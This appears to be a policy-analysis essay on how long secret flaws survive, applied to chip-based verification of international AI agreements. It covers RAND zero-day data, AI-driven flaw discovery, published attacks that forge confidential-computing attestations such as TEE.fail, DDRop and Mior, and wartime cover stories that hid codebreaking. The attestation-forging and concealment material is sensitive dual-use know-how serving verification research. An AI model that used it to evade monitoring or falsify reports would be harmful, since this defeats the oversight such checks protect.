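The Shadow Brokers' theft of NSA tools offers a small direct test of how often someone else finds a secret flaw. One of the group's releases included five serious flaws. Someone else had already found one of them, and the software's maker had fixed it. One in five is higher than RAND's yearly figures, but the NSA had held the flaws for unknown periods. Herr and colleagues also advise scepticism because nobody knows how typical those five were.

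### An exploit seller's estimate

Logan Brown, the chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days for both attack and defence, thought RAND's average was too long. He told Motherboard that in his experience zero-days lasted between a month and three years, with an average closer to one year. He added that repairs and disclosures had become much more common over the previous five years or so. If the risk of discovery is constant, an average life of one year means a 63% chance of discovery each year.

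Brown gave no data, and his company's policy may have shaped his experience. Ablon and Bogart report that in 2016 the company, Exodus, began telling software makers about the flaws in its customer feed after 90 days, which would shorten the lives of its own exploits. Sellers may also be content with short-lived exploits. One team of exploit developers told RAND that it preferred its flaws to last only 18 months, so that customers would come back for new ones.

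Still, RAND's data offer some support for Brown. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Programmers unknowingly removed the flaws behind two of them, and the other seven lasted slightly less than a year and a half on average. The sample is tiny, but more people know about a flaw once someone has offered it for sale. A state that found its own chip break and told nobody would be in a better position than a customer of Exodus.

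### Rivals who also keep quiet

Neither study can detect when someone else finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. RAND counted an exploit as alive if the public had not heard of it, even if foreign intelligence services were using the same flaw. Suppose the public finds 6 of 100 secret flaws in a year and a rival service independently finds 20. Under RAND's method, only 6 would count as dead, though about 25 would no longer be exclusive to their original holder.

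Ablon and Bogart could not get data on a rival's stockpile, so they used public discovery as a substitute. They assumed that public researchers and rival services overlap with BUSBY to a similar extent, and they call this assumption weak. Public discovery could understate the overlap with rival services, which may use the same methods on the same products and so find the same flaws. It could also overstate the overlap because, as Clary points out, rival services have different targets and may be searching in very different places.

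This gap matters more for chip safeguards than for spying. A spy can often keep using an exploit that a rival service also knows, as long as neither reports it. But if the verifying state's intelligence service finds the flaw behind a chip break and keeps it secret, the false reports may no longer deceive that state, even though a study like RAND's would still list the break as alive.

The verifying state's engineers might find a flaw that lets a chip send false reports without learning whether anyone had used it to cheat. They would probably then look much harder at power use and other outside evidence.

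The studies also provide little evidence about how using an exploit affects its survival, which the Axelrod–Iliev model treats as the difference between persistence and stealth. BUSBY sold its exploits and did not know which ones its customers used, or how often. None of the researchers RAND interviewed thought that a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, but they had little way of knowing. The 13.5% figure therefore covers both used and unused exploits, and it cannot be used to estimate how much extra risk a state would run by using a break every day on 100,000 chips.

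RAND's average life also doesn't account for theft or accidental repair, either of which can end an exploit's usefulness. Clary raises the risk of theft, which ended the NSA's exclusive use of EternalBlue. RAND's survival analysis left out the 21 flaws that programmers had unknowingly removed, though the researchers RAND interviewed thought that such changes disabled most of their exploits. In BUSBY's records, discovery by outsiders was more than three times as common as accidental repair. Whichever is right, a state is more likely to lose an unused software exploit in a given year than outsiders are to discover it.

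### What AI search has changed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, since patched, was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* puts the number of flaws in the thousands and mentions a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. PC Gamer reports that fuzzers and human reviewers had all missed a flaw in FFmpeg's code.

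The model improved most visibly at turning flaws into attacks. It produced 181 working attacks from flaws it had found in Firefox, while Anthropic's previous leading model produced two. Because this figure counts attacks rather than separate flaws, it shows that building exploits has become much easier but is weaker evidence about finding flaws. Human developers were already fairly quick at building exploits. BUSBY's median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, though one exploit took 955.

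Searching for flaws has also become cheap. Anthropic, quoted in PC Gamer, said the search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost around $500. RAND's interviewees said in 2017 that governments typically paid $50,000 to $100,000 for a usable exploit, though not every finding is one.

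The ages of these flaws show that a great many survived years of human search, so an intelligence service that found them earlier could have kept them secret for a long time. But the ages do not show how long anyone knew about the flaws. Mythos may have been the first to find the 27-year-old flaw, in which case the time RAND measured, from the first secret discovery to the public one, would be zero.

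Faster search can shorten the lives of secret exploits or give intelligence services more of them, depending on who is searching. In a simple illustration, programmers add 100 exploitable flaws a year to a large product. On average, the public takes ten years to find and repair each flaw, and an intelligence service takes 20 years to find it secretly. In the long run, the product contains 1,000 open flaws, and the service knows of a third of them. The table shows what happens when AI makes one side or both ten times faster.

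| Who searches ten times faster | Exploits in the stockpile | Average life of each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 333 | 10 years |
| Only the intelligence service | 833 | 10 years |
| Only the public | 5 | 1 year |
| Both | 33 | 1 year |

If both sides speed up equally, the stockpile shrinks and each exploit in it lasts less time. The stockpile stays at 333 only if AI also leads programmers to create ten times as many flaws, and even then each exploit lasts a year instead of ten. The illustration assumes that somebody repairs every flaw the public finds. If flaws are found faster than they are repaired, which is the worry behind recent calls for faster disclosure, exploits will last longer than the table shows.

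The first to benefit from Mythos were mostly defenders. Anthropic at first limited access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud division, and Mozilla used the model to find and fix the 271 Firefox flaws mentioned earlier. These repairs should have stopped some secret exploits from working. But none of these counts shows how many of the repaired flaws an intelligence service already held, so they can't show whether secret exploits now stop working sooner. A service could find out by comparing each month's repairs with its own stockpile, much as RAND did with BUSBY's, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

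Exploits found before 2026 are probably the most likely to be uncovered by others, because nobody chose them with AI search in mind. An intelligence service can now run a similar AI model over the same code before relying on a new exploit, and keep only the flaws that the model misses. If services do this, the average lifespan of exploits could fall sharply for a few years and then partly recover.

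### From software to chips

A chip safeguard includes software that starts the chip, computes the fingerprint and signs the report. This code can contain the same kinds of mistakes as a browser, and AI models can search it in the same way if given a copy. RAND's figures are most relevant to this software and much less relevant to circuits, since only one of the 207 exploits needed physical access to hardware.

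Fewer people look for flaws in AI chips than in software. RAND's interviewees put the number of top exploit developers worldwide at somewhere between 300 and 3,000, and Bugcrowd alone had more than 26,000 people signed up to look for flaws. Almost all of them can get a browser for free, but a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and someone who rents one through a cloud company can't take it apart. These barriers should slow public discovery. They do much less to slow the two searchers who matter most to a cheating state, the manufacturer and the verifying state's intelligence service, because both can afford the chips and have a strong reason to look.

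Closed designs may give less protection than one would expect. In RAND's data, exploits lasted about as long on average for open-source products (6.5 years) as for closed ones (6.9 years). But this may not hold for chips. Anyone can run a closed program on an ordinary computer and study what it does, while an outsider needs a laboratory to study a closed circuit, even with AI. The mathematics behind a chip's signatures is usually public and can be studied without a chip. The weaknesses that AI companies announced in December 2026 were of this mathematical kind.

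The state being checked owns the machines it is attacking, so RAND's closest category is local exploits, which require some existing access to the target. These lasted 7.6 years on average, compared with 5.1 years for remote exploits, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

Software changes constantly, and each change may expose or remove a hidden flaw. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured this by comparing 87 versions of three open-source products. He assumed that programmers would notice or remove a well-hidden flaw only if they changed the line containing it, but would notice an obvious one if they changed anything in the same file. The chance that this has happened after n new versions is:

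A(1 − e^(−λn))

Here A is the share of the code that programmers will ever change, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which they change it. For lines of C++, Firefox's main programming language, A was 0.78 and λ was 0.037, so a well-hidden flaw had about a 24% chance of being disturbed within ten versions. For whole files, A was 0.87 and λ was 0.30, so an obvious flaw had about an 83% chance of being disturbed in that time. Some code hardly ever changes, so the longer a flaw has survived, the more likely it is to survive the next version.

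Updates can't accidentally remove a flaw in a chip's circuits, because the circuits don't change after manufacture. The closest match in software is the 13 immortal exploits in BUSBY's records, which are in products that nobody maintains any more. If the flaw is in the chip's updatable code, however, the next update may remove it by accident. The checked state could refuse to install the update, but the verifying state can demand a fingerprint of the new version. The checked state could then avoid updating only if its break can forge fingerprints.

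The largest difference between software flaws and chip flaws is how easily they can be repaired. RAND could treat a flaw's publication as the end of an exploit's useful life because software makers usually issue a fix and many users install it. A flaw in a chip's circuits may remain exploitable for years after publication, so RAND's figures would understate the useful life of a break that unlocks computing power. They would overstate the useful life of a break used to send false reports, because the verifying state may stop trusting the reports even if the public never learns of the flaw.

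## Hardware flaws found by researchers and in espionage tools

Almost all the exploits RAND studied targeted software, so evidence about hardware must come from manufacturers' counts, published attacks and the few state tools that someone happened to find. Much of this evidence concerns *confidential computing*, a set of processor features that encrypt a program's memory and attest to what is running. Cloud customers use it so that they don't have to trust the cloud company. Intel's main version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Safeguards that report an AI chip's workload would probably build on similar features.

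### Fifty-five flaws in a year

Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for the root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the first code it runs. Baker and colleagues cite the figure as one sign that these features have a mixed record at best. Intel competes with AMD, though, and its count doesn't show how many of the flaws would let anyone forge an attestation.

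Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said it had no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies that do have one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the worst hardware flaws, and a state that wanted to cheat on an agreement could easily pay more.

Intel reports much better figures. Bryant (2026), an Intel manager, writes in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that the company fixed 21 hardware flaws in 2024 and that its own staff found all of them. In processors released since the start of 2023, outsiders had found ten flaws in AMD's and one in Intel's, a difference that Intel (2026) credits to its security work.

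Intel's products may be safer, but the figures also depend on who looks for flaws and which kinds are counted. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a 2025 review by a team that included Google's confidential-computing engineers. The team found one flaw that let a server's operator take over a protected machine completely, and four that leaked confidential memory. The review covered firmware, the software built into hardware, so its findings would not appear in a count of hardware flaws.

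Outsiders found AMD's ten flaws at a rate of about three a year. Most flaws are no use for cheating, so an intelligence service might find usable breaks at only a tenth of that rate. Even then, it would have a 45% chance of finding at least one within two years and a 78% chance within five.

Security can improve with effort. People commonly defeated the iPhone's secure boot in the early 2010s, but the methods now publicly known work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that existing chip features may be secure enough, although they think irreparable design flaws are more likely without a major effort.

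### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on the latest Intel and AMD server processors. They extracted the secret keys that sign attestations, even from machines whose attestations showed they were fully up to date. CyberInsider reports that their homemade equipment cost less than $1,000.

The attack also affected Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on an Intel or AMD processor in the same server. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, said they had broken GPU attestation. They ran work on a GPU without its protections while still passing Nvidia's attestation check.

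This is the closest published result to a break of an AI chip safeguard. The check covers a machine's security, not the size of a training run, but a workload report would depend on secret keys in the same way. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already called protecting the chip's key the main security problem for location checks, and warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

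Intel thanked the researchers for their report but did not promise a repair. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning that the product isn't supposed to stop them. This is defensible for a cloud service, where guards and locked doors protect the servers, but in a chip agreement the guards work for the state being checked.

A different team needed even less equipment in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159 per device, not counting labour or research. After a brief visit to install the device, the team could make an Intel machine running any software pass attestation as a trusted one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the affected products omit one kind of memory protection so that encryption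 can cover a cloud server's large memory. This fits a complaint from one of Baker's interviewees that it is very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

Some attacks do not require touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind attestation from AMD's 2021 server processors by software alone. In November 2026 a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack that made a malicious program's attestation describe a harmless program. The attack requires control of the server's software and start-up firmware, which a state being checked would have. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) says that some of the same researchers had already published two attacks on the same part of AMD's protection. Mior was a separate flaw, so repairing the earlier flaw,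 called Fabricked, had not removed it.

| Flaw and year published | Who found it | What they needed | In products since | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkclose, 2024 | Two researchers at the security company IOActive | Privileged software access | 2006 | AMD updated newer models but not some older ones |
| EntrySign, 2025 | Five Google researchers | Privileged software access | 2017 | AMD issued updates |
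| TEE.fail, 2025 | A mainly academic team | Under $1,000 of equipment and access to the server | About 2023 | Intel called it out of scope |
| DDRop, 2026 | Nine researchers from three universities and Google | $159 of parts and a brief visit | About 2023 | Intel and AMD coordinated the announcement with the team |
| Mior, 2026 | ETH Zurich | Control of server software and firmware | 2024, possibly 2021 | AMD scheduled updates from August to December 2026 |

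Sinkclose and EntrySign gave attackers deep control of AMD processors but did not by themselves let them forge attestations. Bryant says that malicious software installed through Sinkclose would be almost undetectable. All five flaws were in products that an intelligence service could have bought and examined from the day they went on sale, and two of the flaws had been present for at least eight years.

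Sound hardware may not be enough if the verifying state can't tell which machine it is communicating with. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A checked state might similarly use a compliant machine to pass the checks while another did the forbidden work.

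### Nvidia's own hardware

Researchers have studied Nvidia's protections for less time than Intel's or AMD's. The stated aim of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) was to explain how Nvidia's confidential computing works so that others could begin testing it.

At the start of April 2026, two teams working independently showed that they could corrupt the memory of Nvidia graphics cards and then take control of the whole computer. Other researchers announced a third attack on the cards' memory a day later, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). This is evidence that people can rediscover hardware flaws quickly, although all of the researchers were adapting a kind of attack already well known from ordinary processors.

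A University of Toronto team had privately reported a related attack, GPUBreach, to Nvidia in November 2025. Nvidia said it might update its security guidance, and Google paid a bounty. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) lists Canada's signals intelligence agency among the project's funders. Some intelligence agencies therefore fund research that makes flaws public, as well as keeping other flaws secret.

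Nvidia had spent a year recommending error correction, which detects and repairs corrupted memory, as the defence against Rowhammer attacks (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026). In August 2026 researchers defeated error correction on the RTX A6000, a workstation card (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). These cards use a different type of memory from Nvidia's main data-centre chips, so the attacks may not work on those chips.

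The nearest parallel to breaking a usage licence involves a card that Nvidia launched in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. It was a version of the A100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, with deliberate limits on its computing power and memory. In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a German hacker conference, Krohn (2026) announced that both limits had been removed. The card could then use 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 8 or 10.

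This took five years, but few people had a reason to try until mining ended and the cards became nearly worthless. The limits were also in firmware, and limits built permanently into the circuits would probably have been harder to remove. A state with 100,000 restricted chips would have a much stronger motive and far more money than the owner of an old mining card.

### Tools attributed to states

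University research can show that hardware flaws exist, but not how intelligence services use them. The best recent example of such use is Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered it in 2023 after noticing suspicious traffic from phones on its own office network. The oldest traces of infection dated from 2019.

In December 2023 Kaspersky researchers reported that the spyware had used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to bypass a hardware protection for the phone's memory. They guessed that Apple's engineers had used the feature for testing or had left it in by mistake, but could not explain how the attackers had learned of it. The attackers might have studied the chips for years or had help from someone with inside knowledge. Apple had already blocked the attack with a software update in July 2023.

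Kaspersky did not name a culprit. Russia's security service blamed the NSA and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. The attackers took care to keep the method secret. Their spyware examined each phone before installing its main component and tried to erase its traces. The campaign overlapped with the years when iPhones seemed to have become much harder to break into, and anyone who relied on publicly known methods would have missed it.

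A cheating state would try to make computers give believable wrong answers, and the malware fast16 did something similar. It spread through networks and quietly altered the results of programs that do precise calculations and simulate physical processes. The effects could range from bad research to damaged equipment. Schneier considers it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says it was used against Iran years before Stuxnet. Because fast16 is software, it is only weak evidence about flaws in chips, but it does suggest that a state can interfere with computing for a long time before the public learns of it.

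In the oldest case in the table below, Soviet agents hid devices in IBM electric typewriters at American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. The devices transmitted what the typists wrote, and earlier security checks had missed them.

| Tool | Time from first known use to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bugged typewriters | 1976 to 1984, about 8 years | A friendly government warned of a similar device, and the NSA then X-rayed the typewriters |
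| fast16 | At least 17 years before the public account in 2026 | Researchers analysed the code |
| Stuxnet | June 2009 to June 2010, about 1 year | A Belarusian antivirus company investigated an Iranian customer's computers that kept restarting |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 to 2023, about 4 years | Kaspersky noticed unusual traffic from its employees' phones |

For fast16, the figure counts the time until publication. It is unclear whether anyone was still using the malware at that point, and Iran could have discovered it much earlier. For Stuxnet, the count starts with the first known wave of infections, so it is shorter than the 17 months that Axelrod and Iliev gave. For Operation Triangulation, the four years cover the whole campaign, and the attackers may have started using the chip feature later than 2019.

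The known discoveries depended mostly on victims being able to examine their own equipment. The NSA could X-ray its typewriters, and Kaspersky could monitor its own network. A verifying state cannot do either with chips in another country's data centre unless the agreement gives its inspectors access. It receives the messages that a break is designed to falsify, but the suspected state owns the machines that might show signs of tampering. In this respect, the table probably makes discovery look easier than it would be for a chip break.

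However, a break used on 100,000 chips would involve far more activity than a typewriter bug, and more people would know about it. Tools that many people share tend to be exposed sooner. Schneier reports that several groups, including spyware companies and suspected state hackers, had used DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits, since at least November 2025. Google's researchers exposed it within about five months, and a version leaked onto the internet a week later. DarkSword relied on software flaws, but sharing a hardware break would carry a similar risk of exposure.

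### What the public record leaves out

Academics build careers by publishing flaws, and security companies win customers by exposing malware, but intelligence services keep the methods they still use secret. The public record therefore includes many flaws that academics found and perhaps no state ever used, but only those state tools whose owners failed to keep them secret.

This makes discovered tools a misleading guide to how long such tools last. Suppose services put one new hardware tool into use each year for 20 years, and each tool has a 5% chance of exposure each year. At the end of that period, outsiders would know of roughly eight of the 20. Those eight would have lasted about six years on average, so an outsider might think six years is normal. The true average at that rate is 20 years. The outsider's estimate is too low because the tools that last longest are still secret.

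RAND could correct for this because BUSBY let it see exploits that nobody had exposed. No outside researcher has comparable records for hardware. The four cases in the table show that secrets of this kind can last for years, but we can't use them to estimate a yearly discovery rate.

The academic record is biased too. Researchers study products they can afford and choose problems they expect to solve within a few years, so popular processors get more attention than specialised chips. A rise in published flaws may mean only that more people are looking for them. Published flaws are also mostly ones that researchers first reported to the manufacturer, so counting them misses any that someone found and sold to a government.

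### Flaws that nobody can repair

Manufacturers can often repair a flaw near the hardware by changing the firmware, as AMD planned to do for Mior. They usually cannot change a chip's circuits or the start-up code permanently written into it, so a flaw there might require replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues illustrate the possible cost using 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

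A secret break is worth more to a state if it relies on a permanent flaw, because no routine update will remove it. Suppose the chips stay in service for five years, successful cheating is worth 1 unit a year, and a unit next year is worth 0.9 today. If the only danger is a 5% yearly chance of exposure, the break is worth 3.7 units. Adding a 10% yearly chance that an update accidentally removes the flaw reduces this to 3.2. The flaw's permanence therefore raises the value of the secret by about a sixth, and by more if the chips stay in service longer.

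Official rules may also favour keeping a permanent flaw secret, because British and American reviewers both consider how likely a flaw is to be fixed. If no fix exists, telling the manufacturer does less to protect people, and publishing the flaw could teach criminals how to use it.

The opposite argument is that an attacker who can exploit a permanent flaw has less to lose from exposure, because the flaw will keep working. This is often true for spies and thieves. In November 2026 researchers published flaws that let an attacker guess the six-digit PIN protecting a computer's disk in at most 20 days instead of 19 years. Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reports that machines with one company's memory chips need new hardware to fix the problem. A thief with one of those machines can still use the method even though it is public.

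The same is true of a usage licence. If the state in the example is exposed after one year, the four years of computing still to come are worth 3.4 units at that point. The state keeps all of this if the flaw in the licence circuitry is permanent. If the manufacturer can repair the flaw, and the state needs the repaired firmware to get its next licence, it may keep only a few months' worth. A state therefore has little reason to hide a permanent licence break just to protect its computing, though it may still fear sanctions or the end of the agreement.

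The argument fails for false attestations and location reports, because a checked state exposed after a year would lose the whole 3.4 units even if every chip could still produce perfect forgeries. It might lose more than that if the flaw were permanent. The two states could repair other flaws by updating the chips and then resume the agreement, but after a permanent one the verifying state might insist on resident inspectors, or withdraw and start its own forbidden training run.

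However, trust may not disappear as soon as a flaw becomes public. Cloud companies still sell confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors after TEE.fail and DDRop, and their customers rely on them to keep attackers away from the servers. A verifying state has no such reassurance, but it could be slow to give up on chips that would cost billions to replace, especially if it had other ways of checking. The checked state might then avoid serious consequences if a university published the flaw, as long as nobody could show that the state had used it to cheat. The state would still have no reason to reveal the flaw on its own.

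## How wartime codebreakers hid their success, and how victims found out

The record of codebreaking in the two world wars is fuller than the record of secret hardware tools because governments eventually opened their archives. Historians can now study breaks that the victims never discovered, how codebreakers hid their success, and what the victims thought was going wrong.

The largest case is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers. Much of it came from Enigma, an electrical machine that scrambled each letter with rotating wheels and a plugboard. Operators changed the machine's settings, called the key, every day, and different branches of the German forces used different keys. Polish mathematicians had broken Enigma in the 1930s. During the war the British read Enigma messages at Bletchley Park, where the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about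 7,000 in early 1944.

Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British intelligence, said in his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that the Germans were "almost right" to think their ciphers unbreakable. They could have made the ciphers unbreakable with difficult but possible changes, and good evidence of a break would have given them a reason to try.

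### Rules for using a decrypt

Britain limited how many people knew about its codebreaking. In September 1941 Prime Minister Winston Churchill noticed that summaries of decrypts about German fuel ships were going to minor headquarters in the desert. He called this "a dangerously large circulation" and pointed out that the commanders-in-chief "can give orders without giving reasons", according to the International Churchill Society (2013). That November he asked General Auchinleck, who commanded British forces in the Middle East, to let nothing from Ultra into the battle zone except as statements on Auchinleck's own authority, with "no trace of origin and not too close a coincidence". Two days later Churchill told Auchinleck to burn the papers he had at the front.

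Those who did receive the intelligence usually got a paraphrase with a false label. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes one message with the prefix OL, for "Orange Leonard", which anyone not in on the secret would have taken for a spy's code name. According to an article published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Churchill called the decrypts "Boniface" so that an enemy who came across the name would suspect a super agent. The British told even the Soviet Union, an ally, that their reports came from senior German officers who were passing news through Switzerland. They had good reason to hide the real source, because they knew from Enigma decrypts that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers.

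The best-known rule applied to convoys supplying the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Before attacking a ship they had found through a decrypt, the British sent an aircraft or submarine to where it would see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew radioed a sighting report, which the enemy intercepted, and the attack began only after that. At times the British sank 40% to 60% of the ships on this route. Hinsley says the enemy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had 25 submarines and three aircraft. He gave these figures in a talk half a century later, so they may be rough.

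This method did not work in the Atlantic, where the British at first used Enigma mainly to steer convoys away from German submarines (U-boats). No sighting report could explain why the Germans were seeing fewer convoys with more U-boats at sea. Britain therefore encouraged them to believe in a fictitious radar that could detect submerged U-boats from hundreds of miles away. It told its airmen to describe this radar if captured and questioned, and let captured U-boat crews write home about it.

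A good cover gives the victim another explanation that fits the same facts. Suppose German investigators initially thought radar was nine times as likely as codebreaking to have caused their U-boat losses. If radar and codebreaking would each produce the same losses, the odds would stay at nine to one no matter how many more U-boats they lost. The odds would change only if something happened that radar could not easily explain.

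Because of these precautions, commanders could not use intelligence if nobody could supply a cover story in time, according to Teaching History with 100 Objects, a British website for schools. It gives the example of Crete in May 1941, where the British commander knew when and where German airborne troops would land but had orders not to rearrange his forces. Bletchley's staff felt at the time that their work had been wasted. Hinsley, who had been one of them, later thought they might have been wrong. Nobody seems to have counted how often the need for cover prevented an action.

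The British could also check whether their precautions were working, because German suspicions tended to appear in decrypted messages. On 9 March 1943, for example, decrypts showed that the Germans had become suspicious of how much the British knew. A state falsifying its chips' reports would have no such warning unless it could read the verifying state's messages.

The secret held even though thousands of people knew it. At the earlier illustrative leak risk of one in a thousand per person per year, a staff of 7,000 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of keeping a secret for a single year. Either the risk per person was far lower in wartime, or leaks did less damage than that calculation assumes, because a leak ends a break only if it reaches the victim and the victim believes it. There is evidence for the second explanation. In 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypts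 to the Soviet embassy in London, but Moscow had no reason to tell Berlin.

### Coventry and the congratulated spy

German bombers devastated the English city of Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. According to a popular story, Churchill knew the target in advance and let the raid happen to protect Ultra. If this were true, it would be the most extreme known example of a government accepting losses to keep a break secret.

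Historians reject the Coventry story. Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020) traces it to a 1974 claim, made soon after Ultra became public, that the decrypts had given five hours' warning. It quotes a rebuttal that Ultra revealed only that a large raid was coming and which radio signals would precede it. Teaching History with 100 Objects also reports general agreement that the decrypts did not identify the target. Hinsley (1992) goes further in an earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, saying there is "no substance" to claims that Ultra was of value during the Blitz. Churchill therefore never faced the choice in the story, so Coventry is not evidence of what he would have sacrificed.

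In another story, the British once had to attack a convoy in fog, when no aircraft could plausibly have seen it. As cover, they supposedly radioed congratulations to an invented spy in Naples, using a cipher they knew the enemy could read. This may have happened, but it should not count as evidence, because there is no sound source for it and Hinsley did not mention it when someone asked him how the British had disguised their knowledge.

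### When the stakes justified the risk

In April 1943 American codebreakers read the timetable for Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's tour of bases in the Solomon Islands. Yamamoto commanded Japan's main fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 18 April American fighters flew more than 400 miles, met his aircraft near the island of Bougainville and shot it down.

Such an exact interception was hard to pass off as luck. The Americans' cover story was that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had spotted the admiral's aircraft. They also said nothing about his death until Japan announced it in May. Japan kept using its main naval code, and the Americans kept reading it, but one success does not show that the odds were good when they risked the secret. Yamamoto was difficult to replace and might never again come within range, so the attack fits the Axelrod–Iliev model,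 in which an owner saves an exploit for rare occasions like this.

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the First World War. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section, intercepted the telegram. Britain wanted to show it to the Americans, but doing so could have revealed that Britain was reading German codes and had found the message by spying on diplomatic cables, including those of the United States.

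The British solved this by having an agent in Mexico obtain the version that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City by commercial telegraph. Its date and heading differed from those on the message sent from Berlin, so when American newspapers published the text on 1 March, it looked as if someone in Washington or Mexico had leaked it. Zimmermann admitted two days later that the telegram was genuine, and the United States declared war in April.

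A verifying state could do something similar if an informer told it about false chip reports. It could use the tip to look for power records or satellite images, then publish those without revealing the informer.

Room 40's secret lasted through the war but not for long afterwards. NSA (1960) recounts that the decrypts escaped official control and that people who had promised to keep quiet told the newspapers and wrote books. The Admiralty suppressed several of the books, but too late. Germany kept its existing ciphers at first while it worked on new ones in great secrecy, and years later Britain could not read many important German networks. The insiders had felt that secrecy no longer mattered once the war was over, which is a discouraging precedent for a state that hopes to hide a chip break through a long peacetime agreement.

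### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

In the first weeks of the war, after Germany conquered Poland in 1939, German investigators found decrypts showing that the Poles had been reading Enigma messages for several years. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret NSA study named after the Polish project, traces how Germany responded.

The Germans interrogated captured Poles, who confirmed that Enigma had been broken but could not or would not explain how. They also studied the machine. Operators at that time sent the setting for each message twice in succession, and the investigators recognised that this repetition could reveal the key. But exploiting it would have required either a special machine or lengthy work on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either. In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure, increased the number of plugboard connections from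 six to ten and kept using Enigma. They also searched French files that year but found no sign of success against Enigma.

The German navy held its own inquiry in October 1941. A bibliography entry for *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) sums up the verdict as "no problems". Early in 1942, still unaware that Bletchley was reading its messages, the navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel. Bletchley could not read those U-boats' messages again until December, about ten months later.

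In January 1943, when Bletchley was again reading their messages, U-boats went two and a half weeks without finding a convoy on the North Atlantic routes to Britain. This renewed the suspicions of their commander, Admiral Dönitz, according to Weapons and Warfare. In August the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at all of its recent meeting points at sea. The same month, German military intelligence passed on a warning that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. It came from an agent in the US Navy Department whom German intelligence considered its best source in Washington. The navy did not settle whether the Allies were reading its messages, and preferred to blame radar and treason.

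Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) says that with this tip Germany had "discovered the biggest secret of the war" but did little about it. Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a study of the German navy's surviving investigations, blames the failure on flawed methods and a refusal to take fairly obvious signs seriously. Investigators accepted that the Allies had better radar, but not that they had better codebreaking technology.

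Meyer's account suggests several more reasons. The Polish officers who talked had been too senior to know the technical details, so the investigators heard that Enigma had been broken but never learned how. Separate agencies also held different parts of the evidence. The navy apparently did not know about the Polish break, and the armed forces' cipher department did not know about the warning from Washington. Some of the people judging Enigma's security also had a personal stake in it. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior official in the cipher department, had helped to develop Enigma's plugboard, and even after the war he would not state as a fact that the Poles had succeeded. A chip manufacturer would have a similar stake if asked whether its own attestations could be false.

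The investigators also tended to look for a traitor or a captured U-boat that could have given the Allies the current settings. Changing the settings more often would have been enough to counter such a leak, so the Germans took many precautions that made Bletchley's work harder but kept the same machine. A much better wheel was ready for production in February 1943, but the Germans postponed a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. A factory had nearly finished 12,000 of the wheels when the war ended.

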